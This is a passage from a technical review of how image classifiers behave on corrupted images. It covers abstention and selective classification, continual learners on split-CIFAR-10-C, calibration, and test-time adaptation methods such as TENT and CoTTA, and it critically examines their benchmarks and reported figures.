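The selective classification gap is Rabanser's term for the distance between this curve and the classifier's own accuracy-coverage curve. In the example with 100 inputs, the classifier was 80% accurate and the system answered 76 inputs, 70 of them correctly. The oracle would have got all 76 right, so the gap at that coverage is 7.9 percentage points.

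The gap between a classifier's accuracy on accepted inputs and its oracle's, averaged over every level of coverage, equals excess AURC, because accuracy on accepted inputs is one minus selective risk. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu and colleagues report excess AURC, in thousandths, of 7.9 for ResNet110 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 82.6 over the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. Corruption therefore widened the average gap from 0.8 to 8.3 percentage points.

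Estimates from *RCL* suggest that the gap between the actual AURC and that of a perfect ranking grows with severity, from an average of about 3.5 points at severity 1 to 17 points at severity 5. The gap can widen even if the ranking gets no worse, because lower accuracy leaves more errors to misrank. With the ranking quality of severity 1 and the accuracy of severity 5, the gap would be about 8 points.

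Rabanser divides the gap into five sources of error, including inputs that are ambiguous even for the best possible classifier, limits of the model, and ranking mistakes. He argues that calibration, which adjusts confidence to match accuracy, can't remove ranking mistakes on its own. If an adjustment changes the scores but not their order, the system still declines the same inputs first.

Zhu and colleagues' results support this. They tested temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all of a network's raw outputs by one number before the softmax step. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it raised ResNet110's failure AUROC from 90.8% to at most 90.9%, even when they chose the number using the test set.

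### Training for a better ranking

Some training methods improve the ranking on corrupted images. Zhu and colleagues noticed that failure AUROC can fall late in training while accuracy is still rising, so a developer who watches only accuracy may keep a model that is worse at abstaining. Their method, FMFP, looks for "flat minima", settings of the network's weights where small changes barely affect the training loss. They reasoned that a prediction that stays correct under such changes probably has a large confidence margin, which should make it easier to separate from an error.

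At each training step, FMFP briefly moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss most. It calculates the update at that point and applies it to the original weights. It also averages the weights from several points in the later part of training. These are the results over all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C:

| Network | Failure AUROC, ordinary training | Failure AUROC, FMFP | Excess AURC, ordinary training | Excess AURC, FMFP |
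|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet110 | 79.9% | 85.2% | 82.6 | 52.5 |
| WideResNet | 83.3% | 88.1% | 63.4 | 37.2 |
| DenseNet | 81.8% | 85.7% | 72.0 | 50.6 |

FMFP improved both excess AURC and AUROC on all three networks. Excess AURC depends on accuracy, so part of its fall could come from fewer errors. The higher AUROC suggests that the ranking also improved, although a network may make different errors with and without FMFP. The comparison does not include accuracy on the corrupted images, so readers cannot calculate how many silent failures FMFP prevented.

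The *RCL* method is designed to detect unfamiliar images as well as errors. Combining FMFP with LogitNorm in a single training run did not work. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it raised AURC from 5.3 with FMFP alone to 13.3, worse than the 9.0 of ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues therefore first train the network to separate errors from correct predictions, then fine-tune it to detect unfamiliar images. They call this "reliable continual learning", but the learning takes place before the test on corrupted images.

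On CIFAR-10-C, the method lowered AURC from 53 to 40 at severity 1 and from 312 to 250 at severity 5. Failure AUROC at severity 5 rose from 72.9% to 78.1%, still below the 85.4% that ordinary training reached at severity 1. The benefit may be smaller for stronger networks. In a test on CIFAR-100 that counted ordinary errors and unknown classes together, a pretrained vision transformer improved only from 29.3 to 29.0.

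Rabanser's 2025 method also uses several stages of a single training run, but combines their predictions instead of averaging their weights. If the predicted class of an input keeps changing between saved versions of the network, the method treats the prediction as uncertain. It does not change the network's design or training loss, and it does not require training several networks. Rabanser reports state-of-the-art selective prediction, but this general result doesn't establish how much the method helps at each severity of CIFAR-10-C.

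### Thresholds set on clean images

Better ranking helps in practice only if the system also has a suitable threshold for abstaining. Failure AUROC and AURC do not measure whether a chosen threshold is suitable, because they summarize performance across all thresholds on the corrupted images. An operator usually has to choose one threshold in advance, using clean images.

Jaeger and colleagues tested ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, using Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm to set confidence thresholds for a target error rate of 15%. On new clean images, the error rate exceeded the target negligibly, if at all. On corrupted images, the algorithm's guarantees began to fail.

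The algorithm also lets the operator choose how certain the guarantee should be. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that a stricter choice might compensate for some expected shift. This could help, but the operator would have to guess how severe the shift will be, and a stricter threshold makes the system decline more inputs even when there is no shift.

Confidence values also became less accurate estimates of the probability that a prediction was correct. For the CNN on CIFAR-10, the average difference between softmax confidence and actual accuracy rose from about 3 percentage points on clean images to 16 on corrupted ones. A hospital that considers an error 20 times as bad as an abstention, and so accepts predictions above 95% confidence, could therefore accept many whose chance of being correct is well below 95%.

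## Continual learners trained on a sequence of tasks and tested on corrupted images

A supervised continual learner receives its classes in stages, whereas the classifiers in FD-Shifts learned all of theirs before testing. Both forgetting and corruption can therefore lower a continual learner's accuracy. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe *MetaMix* as the first study of how corruption affects such learners. They created several benchmarks for it, including split-CIFAR-10-C.

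### How split-CIFAR-10-C works

Wang and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five tasks of two classes each. They trained a ResNet18 on clean images, one task at a time, with a memory of 500 images from earlier tasks. They corrupted only the test images, which cover all five tasks, using the 15 main corruption types at five severities.

The test has two versions. In task-continual learning, the network receives the task's identity with each image, so it only has to choose between two classes, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. In class-continual learning, it has to choose among all ten classes, and guessing gives 10%.

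The basic learner is DER++, which stores each remembered image with its label and the network's raw outputs for it. Later training penalizes the network for moving away from those outputs. Wang and colleagues combined DER++ with six methods that alter the training images, including their own.

One of these, AugMix, applies short chains of operations, such as rotation and shearing, to an image and blends the results with the original in random proportions. A consistency term in the training loss penalizes the network when its predictions differ between versions of the same image. MetaMix uses a small second network to choose the proportions. At each step it randomly splits nine operations into two groups, training the classifier on one and the second network on the other. The split is meant to imitate corruptions the classifier has not encountered.

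The *Supplementary Material for "MetaMix"* (2023) gives these accuracies for CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean | Corrupted, task known | Corrupted, task unknown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DER++ alone | 93.6% | 50.5% | 12.9% |
| With adversarial training | 86.7% | 51.4% | 10.2% |
| With RandAugment | 90.8% | 54.4% | 11.2% |
| With DeepAugment | 83.3% | 49.5% | 10.1% |
| With Maxup | 91.1% | 47.8% | 10.0% |
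| With AugMix | 89.4% | 89.8% | 63.4% |
| With MetaMix | 89.5% | 91.0% | 64.0% |

The clean figures appear to be for known tasks, because the main paper gives DER++ a similar accuracy (93.9%) in that version.

### Doubts about the baseline

Wang and colleagues conclude that leading continual learners are particularly vulnerable to corruption. However, the DER++ results are strange. When the task is known, DER++'s accuracy is between 50.1% and 51.1% on all 15 corruptions, which is no better than guessing. This includes brightness, which barely changes an image at severity 1.

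*Learn, Unlearn and Relearn* (2023) reports 68% accuracy over 19 corruptions for a baseline network that also trained on clean images. That network chose among ten classes. With known tasks, it would choose between only two and get at least 68%, because a correct class that scores highest of ten also scores higher than the one alternative. DER++ trained differently, but its high clean accuracy makes a fall to 50% surprising.

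AugMix and MetaMix also score slightly higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. A difference in how the two sets of images were prepared, such as in pixel scaling, might explain this. The published results neither confirm nor rule this out, so the 40-point gap between DER++ and MetaMix needs independent replication.

The comparison between AugMix and MetaMix is easier to interpret, because both clearly work on the corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, MetaMix leads by 1.2 percentage points with known tasks and by 0.6 with unknown ones, though AugMix is better on five of the 15 corruptions when tasks are unknown. The results average five runs, but the supplement gives their spread only for CIFAR-100. The standard deviation there is about 0.9 points for each method with unknown tasks, so the 0.6-point lead on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance. MetaMix's lead on CIFAR-100 is larger, at 2.4 points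 with known tasks and 3.1 with unknown ones.

Most of the benefit may come from the consistency term, which AugMix also uses. When Wang and colleagues set its weight to zero, MetaMix's accuracy with known tasks fell to 50.45%, the same as DER++ alone.

### Average accuracy and forgetting

Let a(j, i) be the accuracy on task i after training on task j, and let T be the number of tasks. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, use these measures:

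- Learning accuracy is the average of a(i, i), the accuracy on each task immediately after training on it.
- Average accuracy is the average of a(T, i), the accuracy on each task after all the training.
- Forgetting is the average fall in a task's accuracy after training on all later tasks.

The fall for an earlier task i is a(i, i) − a(T, i). Wang and colleagues report backward transfer, which is the same quantity with the opposite sign.

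Graldi and colleagues propose a forgetting rate based on the relative fall in accuracy, because the absolute fall can favor a learner that retains a smaller share of its original accuracy. Suppose one learner falls from 100% to 80% on an earlier task, while another falls from 40% to 30%. The second fell by 10 points and the first by 20, but the second lost 25% of its original accuracy, compared with 20% for the first.

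Split-CIFAR-10-C contains a real example. Learning accuracy follows from the published average accuracy and backward transfer, because the last task has had no time to be forgotten. These are the results on corrupted images with unknown tasks, with the middle and last columns calculated:

| Method | Forgetting on earlier tasks | Learning accuracy | Average accuracy | Relative fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
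| DeepAugment | 25.4 points | 30% | 10% | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 28.4 points | 33% | 10% | 69% |
| MetaMix | 28.6 points | 87% | 64% | 26% |

MetaMix loses the most points to forgetting, although it is by far the best of the three learners. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that backward transfer is no longer meaningful here, because accuracy that is already very low can't fall much further.

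A relative fall in accuracy can also mislead, because it ignores the accuracy expected from guessing. If accuracy on a two-class task falls from 60% to 50%, the relative fall is only 17%, but the learner now does no better than guessing. Whichever measure of forgetting a study uses, readers also need the accuracy on a task before and after training on later tasks.

The term "average accuracy" also has two meanings. *LCA* (Tran, Vargas and Than, 2026) tests its learner after every stage and averages the results. If a learner has 90% accuracy after the first task and 60% over both tasks after the second, *LCA*'s measure gives 75%, while the measure defined above gives 60%.

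### Separating forgetting from corruption

A low final score on corrupted images doesn't show what went wrong. Here are two invented learners tested on the first task of a sequence:

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean images, just after learning | 95% | 95% |
| Corrupted images, just after learning | 90% | 55% |
| Clean images, after all tasks | 55% | 90% |
| Corrupted images, after all tasks | 50% | 50% |

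Both learners finish at 50%. Learner A's main problem is forgetting, so a larger memory might help. Learner B retains the task well but performs poorly on corrupted images, so it needs different training images or a stronger network.

To separate the causes, an evaluator needs the accuracy on each task under every corruption, measured at every stage after the learner has trained on that task. Five tasks give 15 combinations of task and stage. Testing each combination on clean images and on the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C gives 1,140 accuracy figures.

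Wang and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of tasks learned and, separately, against corruption severity. MetaMix stays more accurate than AugMix as the number of tasks grows, and accuracy falls as severity rises. The plots therefore don't show whether corruption reduces accuracy more on old tasks than on recent ones. If it does, a learner could appear robust when tested on its newest classes and still make many errors on older ones.

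### Local Classifier Alignment

Tran and colleagues train a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. They add a small set of trainable parameters to the network and merge the changes from each task. As a result, the network's internal features keep changing while the classifiers for earlier tasks stay fixed, which creates a mismatch between them.

Local Classifier Alignment (LCA) needs no stored images. It keeps the mean and covariance of each class's features and uses them to generate artificial examples for retraining the classifiers. The training loss also penalizes large differences in loss between examples of the same class, which is meant to make predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input.

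The robustness score is the average accuracy over 19 corruption types and five severities in CIFAR-100-C. LCA raised this score by more than 2 percentage points over the same learner without the alignment step, and accuracy rose on every corruption. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, LCA raised accuracy averaged over stages from 92.8% to 94.8%. The similar gain on clean images suggests that LCA may have improved accuracy generally, without reducing the accuracy lost to corruption.

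The LCA and MetaMix results come from very different experiments, so they cannot show which method is better. The differences include:

- **Corruption types:** MetaMix uses 15 and LCA uses 19. If a learner gets 60% on the main 15 and 75% on the four extra types, its average rises to 63.2%. That increase is larger than the reported benefit of LCA.
- **Pretraining:** Wang and colleagues do not mention pretraining for their ResNet18, while LCA starts with a network that already has useful features from ImageNet. Pretraining may also have helped the transformer in FD-Shifts.
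- **Memory:** Increasing the memory from 500 to 3,000 images raised AugMix from 23.0% to 34.2% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images with unknown tasks. MetaMix got 26.1% with the smaller memory, so AugMix with more memory beats it by 8 points.
- **Training images:** On CIFAR-10 with unknown tasks, MetaMix got 69.8% on known corruptions and 64.0% on unknown ones. Even the "unknown" test is partly a matter of degree, because some training operations alter an image's contrast, and so does one of the test corruptions.

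*Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a dataset called Corrupted Split-CIFAR-10 and applies glass corruption to all the training images of the first task to control how similar the tasks are. Despite the similar name, split-CIFAR-10-C keeps the training images clean.

### Calibration after a sequence of tasks

Accuracy does not show whether a learner would abstain on its errors. Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024) examined whether continual learners' confidence matches their accuracy in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*. They suggest that users could reject low-confidence predictions, but they measure calibration and do not test a system that abstains.

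Their measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into ten groups by confidence. It finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. These are some of the results on clean CIFAR-100 images, where the learners trained on ten classes at a time and had to choose among all 100:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
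|---|---:|---:|
| All classes together | 64.4% | 14.6% |
| One task at a time, no protection against forgetting | 7.9% | 72.4% |
| Replay of stored images | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| DER++ | 35.2% | 36.5% |
| DER++ with matrix scaling and replayed calibration | 37.3% | 8.5% |
| Replay with temperature scaling and replayed calibration | 15.3% | 14.6% |

If DER++ was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 72%, roughly twice its accuracy. A threshold set as if this confidence were a true probability would accept many errors even on uncorrupted images.

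Ordinary calibration methods adjust confidence using images from the current task, so they may not suit earlier tasks. Replayed calibration also uses stored validation images from those tasks. With matrix scaling, which adds a layer to adjust the network's outputs, replayed calibration cut DER++'s calibration error from 36.5% to 8.5%. That layer stays in place during training on the next task, so calibration can also change what the network learns and how accurate it is.

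Calibration error is a poor substitute for a combined score. The learner in the last row has the same calibration error as the one trained on all classes together, but less than a quarter of its accuracy. Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking of predictions either. A learner with 37% accuracy that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.37 has no calibration error, but its confidence cannot separate errors from correct answers.

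Kundargi, Thopalli and Gokhale (2026), in *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning*, report that the order of training can improve calibration. Their method, SACK, initially gives more weight to new classes that resemble concepts the network has already learned, then gradually equalizes the weights. They also report better robustness, but neither result measures how many errors a system would catch by abstaining.

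### Unfamiliar classes and forgotten ones

Research on out-of-distribution detection tests whether a continual learner can recognize when an image belongs to a class it has never learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) covers design principles and benchmarking for this problem. A separate study, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026), measures AUROC, average precision, and the false-positive rate when the detector correctly identifies 95% of positive cases. It takes these measurements after the last task, averages them over the tasks, and reports classification accuracy separately.

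The usual out-of-distribution test counts a detector as correct when it accepts a familiar image, even if the classifier mislabels that image. Forgetting creates many more of these errors. If a network learned to recognize frogs in its first task but now calls most of them deer, the test still counts accepting those images as correct. The set of familiar classes also grows after every task, so results from different stages measure performance on different problems.

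### Measuring partial forgetting

Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *The Gentle Collapse*, use the softmax outputs to measure how badly a learner has forgotten a class. They give an example in which two models misclassify an image whose true class is the first of four:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Softmax outputs | 0.48, 0.49, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.15 |
| Probability of the true class | 0.48 | 0.05 |
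| Rank of the true class | 2nd | 4th |
| Confusion margin | 0.99 | 0.35 |

Confusion margin is 1 plus the probability of the true class minus the highest class probability. Both models score zero for accuracy on this image, but Model A gave the true class a probability close to its highest. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, a system would reject Model A's prediction and accept Model B's, so only Model B would cause a silent failure.

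Anwar and colleagues proposed six such metrics, including three based on the rank of the true class, and tested them on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks. In 31 cases where a class's accuracy had fallen to zero, the middle half of the confusion margins ranged from 0.32 to 0.50, so the metric still distinguished degrees of forgetting.

The metrics can also be used to choose which stored images to replay. Compared with uniform replay, choosing images by recent changes in a logarithmic version of the rank raised final accuracy from 36.3% to 41.7% and reduced forgetting from 53.2 to 44.5 points. But ordinary training loss, used in the same way, did about as well, with 41.4% accuracy and 43.7 points of forgetting, so the new metrics may not be necessary for this purpose.

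All six metrics require the correct label, so a deployed system cannot use them to decide when to abstain. Confusion margin equals 1 for every correct prediction, even if the network has only 30% confidence in it, so it cannot be used to detect when a confidence threshold would exclude many correct answers.

None of these studies reports both coverage and silent failures on corrupted images, although other work may. Wang and colleagues report results only for learners that always answer. With unknown tasks, MetaMix would fail silently on 36% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. An abstaining system might catch most of those errors or very few, depending on the confidence scores. Researchers who saved the softmax outputs and correct labels from such a test could calculate both measures without retraining the learner.

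## Comparing methods that adapt during testing: the CIFAR-10-C sequence and longer streams

Unlike supervised continual learners, test-time adaptation methods change the network during the test. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called CoTTA and the version of this test that has become standard. A different group developed MetaMix.

### The sequence of 15 corruptions

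On CIFAR-10-C, the test works like this:

1. The experimenters take as the source model a WideResNet-28, a convolutional network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images.
2. They feed it the 10,000 test images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, one batch at a time and without labels.
3. The network classifies each batch, and these predictions count towards its score. The method then makes one update to the network before the next batch arrives.
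4. After the last batch, the stream changes to shot noise, and later to the other 13 main corruptions in a fixed order. The method gets no signal that the corruption has changed, and the experimenters do not restore the source model.
5. They calculate the error rate on each corruption and report the mean of the 15 rates.

The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual batch size as 200 images. The whole sequence has 150,000 images, so it involves 750 updates. It covers 15 of the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, all at the harshest severity. The network answers every time, so coverage is 100% and the mean error equals the share of inputs that end as silent failures.

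These are some of the error rates that Wang and colleagues report, in percent:

| Method | Gaussian noise (1st) | Shot noise (2nd) | Contrast (12th) | JPEG (15th) | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 72.3 | 65.7 | 46.7 | 30.3 | 43.5 |
| New normalization statistics only | 28.1 | 26.1 | 12.6 | 27.3 | 20.4 |
| TENT, reset before each corruption | 24.8 | 23.5 | 12.1 | 24.2 | 18.6 |
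| TENT, no reset | 24.8 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| CoTTA | 24.3 | 21.3 | 10.6 | 17.3 | 16.2 |

Re-estimating the normalization statistics, the simplest of these methods, provides about 85% of CoTTA's improvement over the source model. More elaborate methods improve on it by only a few percentage points.

### How TENT and CoTTA update the network

A normalization layer takes each signal x inside the network, subtracts the signal's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and outputs

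γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are numbers that the network learned in training. The source model uses the μ and σ of clean images. Noise or fog changes the typical strength of the signals, so those values no longer fit. The simplest repair is to recalculate μ and σ from the current batch. Nothing carries over to the next batch, so mistakes cannot accumulate.

TENT makes the same repair and also adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy of its predictions. A case with only two classes shows the effect. Let z be the difference between the network's raw outputs for the two classes, so that the first class has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the entropy with respect to z is

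−z·p(1 − p)

TENT moves against this slope, which pushes z further from zero, whether z is positive or negative. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so if the network gives a photograph of a frog a 60% chance of being a deer, the update pushes the prediction further towards "deer".

All images pass through the same γ and β, so each update also affects later predictions. Updates can help while most predictions are right, because they mostly strengthen correct answers. But entropy also reaches zero if the network puts every image in the same class with complete confidence. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with equal numbers of images, so such a network would be right 10% of the time.

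CoTTA tries to make its own predictions a safer guide. It keeps two copies of the source model, a teacher and a student, and repeats these steps for each batch:

1. The teacher classifies each image. Its predictions count towards the score and also serve as targets for the student. If the source model has low confidence in an image, the target is instead the teacher's average prediction over 32 randomly altered copies.
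2. The student changes its weights to bring its predictions closer to the targets. Unlike TENT, CoTTA trains all the weights, not only γ and β.
3. The teacher moves slightly towards the student. Each new teacher weight is α times the old one plus (1 − α) times the student's weight.
4. Each weight in the student has a 1% chance of returning to its source value.

On CIFAR-10-C, the averaged teacher lowered the error from TENT's 20.7% to 18.3%, the altered copies lowered it further to 17.4%, and the random restoration lowered it to 16.2%.

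The last two steps keep the network close to the source model. Over the 50 batches of one corruption, about 40% of the student's weights return to their source values at least once. The teacher changes even more slowly. With α at 0.999, which Maharana and colleagues describe as typical, the source weights still make up 47% of CoTTA's teacher after all 750 updates in the standard sequence, even without the random restoration.

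### How errors accumulate

TENT's results on CIFAR-10-C show that carrying over adaptation from earlier corruptions can help or harm accuracy. Without a reset, TENT's error on shot noise was 20.6%, compared with 23.5% after a reset, probably because the network had just adapted to Gaussian noise, which is similar. On contrast, its error was 20.3% without a reset and 12.1% after one. The images and the method were the same in both cases, so the 8-point difference comes from what the network had carried over from the previous 11 corruptions.

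TENT was 5.5 points better than new normalization statistics alone over the first three corruptions and 1.7 points worse over the other 12. A sequence of only the first three would have clearly favored TENT. The means over all 15 corruptions, 20.7% and 20.4%, don't show this reversal.

The damage was much greater on CIFAR-100-C. Wang and colleagues used a different network there, a ResNeXt-29, but kept the same settings for the methods. TENT's error rose from 37% on the first corruption to 90% on the last. Harder images do not explain the rise, as four corruptions of nearly equal difficulty for the simplest method show:

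| Position in the sequence | New statistics only | TENT, no reset | CoTTA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1st, Gaussian noise | 42.1% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| 5th, glass blur | 41.9% | 51.2% | 38.0% |
| 10th, fog | 41.5% | 71.1% | 40.3% |
| 15th, JPEG | 41.2% | 90.4% | 33.5% |

With more classes, the network makes more errors at the start, and TENT reinforces them. Over the full sequence, TENT's mean error was 60.9%, compared with 46.4% for the source model and 32.5% for CoTTA.

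In another test on CIFAR-10-C, the severity of each corruption rose gradually from 1 to 5 and fell back to 1 before the next corruption began. Although this corruption was milder on average than in the standard test, TENT had a higher error (30.7% compared with 20.7%), probably because the stream was longer, with nine stages for each corruption instead of one. The source model's error was lower than in the standard test (24.8% compared with 43.5%). CoTTA had an error of 10.4%, and new statistics alone had 13.7%.

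### Eleven methods within 2.3 points

Maharana and colleagues list 23 methods on the standard CIFAR-10-C sequence, 21 of them with the WideResNet-28. These are the 11 best of the 21:

| Method | Year | Mean error |
|---|---:|---:|
| RMT | 2023 | 13.9% |
| VDP | 2023 | 14.0% |
| RoTTA | 2023 | 14.7% |
| PLF | 2024 | 14.8% |
| PSMT | 2024 | 14.8% |
| PALM | 2025 | 15.5% |
| SoTTA | 2023 | 15.8% |
| PETAL | 2023 | 15.9% |
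| DSS | 2024 | 16.0% |
| SATA | 2024 | 16.1% |
| CoTTA | 2022 | 16.2% |

Neighbouring methods differ by 0.2 points on average, and none of the 2024 and 2025 methods beats the best two from 2023. Continual-MAE has the lowest error in the full list, 12.6%, but it uses a vision transformer. The list doesn't include the same transformer's error without adaptation, so a reader can't tell how much of this result is due to the method rather than the network.

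RMT also has an advantage over CoTTA because it replays examples from the source training data, which the CoTTA protocol does not allow. A hospital that receives a trained network without the patient records it was trained on could not use RMT in this form.

Figures for the same method can also differ between papers. The survey reports a 34.2% error for TENT on CIFAR-100-C with a ResNeXt-29, while the CoTTA paper reports 60.9%. The source models have almost identical errors (46.5% and 46.4%), so the networks are probably the same. Resets between corruptions or a lower learning rate could explain the gap. Maharana and colleagues took their results from original publications and shared benchmark studies, and a list compiled this way can mix settings that favor some methods.

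### Settings chosen with the test labels

Every adaptation method has hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that someone must choose before the test. A developer who tries several values on CIFAR-10-C and reports the best has used the test labels, although the method itself never sees them. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how much this matters. They ran each tunable method with eight or 16 settings on five datasets, then chose among the settings in different ways. These are some of the accuracies on ImageNet-C, where the source model gets 18.0%:

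| Method | Best setting by test labels | Best by accuracy on clean images | Lowest entropy | Median setting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EATA | 36.0% | 28.9% | 2.0% | 18.7% |
| AdaContrast | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 18.9% |
| TENT | 31.4% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 28.8% |
| MEMO | 25.0% | 24.2% | 22.6% | 24.2% |

EATA, a version of TENT that skips uncertain and repetitive images, ranks first when experimenters use the test labels to choose settings. When they choose by accuracy on clean images instead, EATA drops 7 points and falls behind AdaContrast. EATA also had 16 settings to try, compared with eight for TENT, which gave it more chances of a lucky result.

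Choosing the setting with the lowest entropy works very badly for TENT and EATA, because both methods already minimize entropy and the most confident setting is one where the network has collapsed.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends choosing settings on the four extra corruption types of ImageNet-C and applying them to other datasets. It also reports that very simple methods can match sophisticated ones after proper tuning. But settings do not always transfer. When Cygert and colleagues chose EATA's settings on CIFAR-100-C and applied them to ImageNet-C, accuracy was 14.6%, lower than without adaptation. Labels for 100 random test images were usually enough to find a setting within one point of the best. This is practical for an operator who can pay for 100 labels, but the method then requires labels.

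The length of the stream also matters when choosing settings. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT reached 59.6% accuracy with settings chosen on another dataset, compared with 60.2% for the best settings. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the stream ten times, settings chosen the same way gave 28.7%, while the best gave 60.4%. A learning rate that looks safe on a short stream can therefore be far too high for a long one.

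### Other causes of a one-point difference

Random variation between runs is probably too small to explain a one-point gap. Wang and colleagues ran CoTTA on CIFAR-10-C with five random seeds, and the standard deviation was 0.1 points. But repeating a run with new seeds shows only how stable a result is under one set of conditions. The following choices also differ between papers or stay fixed in all of them.

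**Corruption order.** In the gradual test on CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA's error varied by ±0.2 points across ten corruption orders. On ImageNet-C it varied by ±1.8 points, about half of CoTTA's 3.5-point lead over TENT. The standard CIFAR-10-C test always uses the same order, starting with the three types of noise. Maharana and colleagues warn that methods implicitly exploit this predictable order.

Small batches give poor estimates of the normalization statistics. They also lead to more updates, with 1,000 per corruption for batches of 10 compared with 50 for batches of 200. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) tested TENT on CIFAR-10-C with a network that normalizes each image separately. Results varied a lot between batch sizes of 1 and 16, but much less between 16 and 128. Networks that normalize over the whole batch depend more directly on its size, and Maharana and colleagues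 say that methods based on batch normalization layers generally need batches of 64 images or more. They also attribute part of RMT's strong result to the large batches in the standard test.

A method can help one architecture and harm another. In one long test on ImageNet images, EATA raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 17.3% to 35.4% but lowered that of a vision transformer from 42.0% to 38.5%. Many transformers have few or no batch normalization layers, so methods designed to adapt those layers have little or nothing to adjust.

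**Augmentation during pretraining.** In the same test, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix had 27.9% accuracy before adaptation, more than 10 points above the ordinary ResNet-50. With EATA it reached 46.5%, compared with 35.4% for the ordinary network. Both networks used the same adaptation method, so this 11-point difference comes from pretraining. Pretraining augmentation also affects comparisons between datasets, because the CIFAR-100 network in the CoTTA paper came from the AugMix study. That may be why its error without adaptation, 46.4%, is only slightly higher than the CIFAR-10 network's 43.5%, although CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes.

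**Augmentation during the test.** Cygert and colleagues point out that RMT, AdaContrast and MEMO alter images during adaptation with some of the same operations that produced the benchmark, which can give them an advantage. CoTTA does this too, since its altered copies include Gaussian noise and blur. Adding those copies lowered its error by an average of 3.1 points on the three types of noise but only 0.3 points on the other 12 corruptions. The overlap may not be the whole explanation, because the network already made many errors on noise. Even so, CoTTA would lose most of the benefit in a test without noise.

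**Balanced classes.** The standard stream mixes the ten classes evenly, but a camera in a forest might see only deer for an hour. If a batch contains only deer, subtracting its mean removes much of what makes deer recognizable. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) tested entropy minimization on a stream with little variety within each batch. The network collapsed at two of the three learning rates, while its entropy kept falling as if adaptation were going well. The collapse showed only in the accuracy, which an operator can't measure without labels.

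**Computing time.** MEMO adapts to each image separately and is about ten times slower than the other methods in the study by Cygert and colleagues. The standard test does not penalize slow methods. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023), most methods did worse at every batch size once the test accounted for their speed, although SHOT improved. *Tempora* (2026) tests nine methods under time limits on ImageNet-C. It uses default settings and one random seed, and it resets each method between corruptions, so it doesn't measure how errors accumulate across corruptions.

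A shared benchmark can hold many of these choices constant. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) introduced TTAB, a benchmark of ten methods, because inconsistent settings had made earlier results hard to assess. According to the summary in *BoTTA* (2025), a later benchmark for phones and other small devices, TTAB's main findings were that the methods are sensitive to hyperparameters, depend on the model, and have limited robustness. A one-point lead on the CIFAR-10-C sequence is therefore weak evidence that a method is better, unless the comparison used the same network, data access, batch size, and procedure for choosing settings.

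### Continually Changing Corruptions

Even a carefully controlled comparison can be too short. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, studied the ImageNet version of the sequence, which joins the 15 corruptions at severity 5 into a stream of 750,000 images. They say that a method has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the source model, and they saw three problems with using this stream to detect collapse:

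- Some methods were still getting worse when it ended. CoTTA's accuracy was falling but remained above the source model's.
- The difficulty jumps from one corruption to the next, which makes it hard to tell a failing method from a hard corruption. The same is true of CIFAR-10-C, where the source model's error is 9% on brightness and 73% on impulse noise.
- The corruption always changes abruptly, while outdoors day turns to night gradually.

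Their replacement, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to every image, each with a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. For example, an image might have motion blur at 2.5 and then Gaussian noise at 1.25.

To control the difficulty, Press and colleagues first measured it for every combination of the 210 ordered pairs of corruptions and 441 pairs of severities. They applied each combination to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50, which meant classifying about 463 million images.

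A run starts with one corruption at a severity that gives the target accuracy. At each step, the generator either lowers that corruption's severity by 0.25 or raises a second corruption's severity by 0.25, whichever keeps the expected accuracy closer to the target. The first corruption fades into the second, which then fades into a third. Each step lasts 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, depending on the chosen speed.

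The target accuracies are 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Each level has three speeds and three corruption orders, which makes 27 runs of 7.5 million images each. One run takes about 117,000 updates in batches of 64, compared with 750 updates in the standard CIFAR-10-C test.

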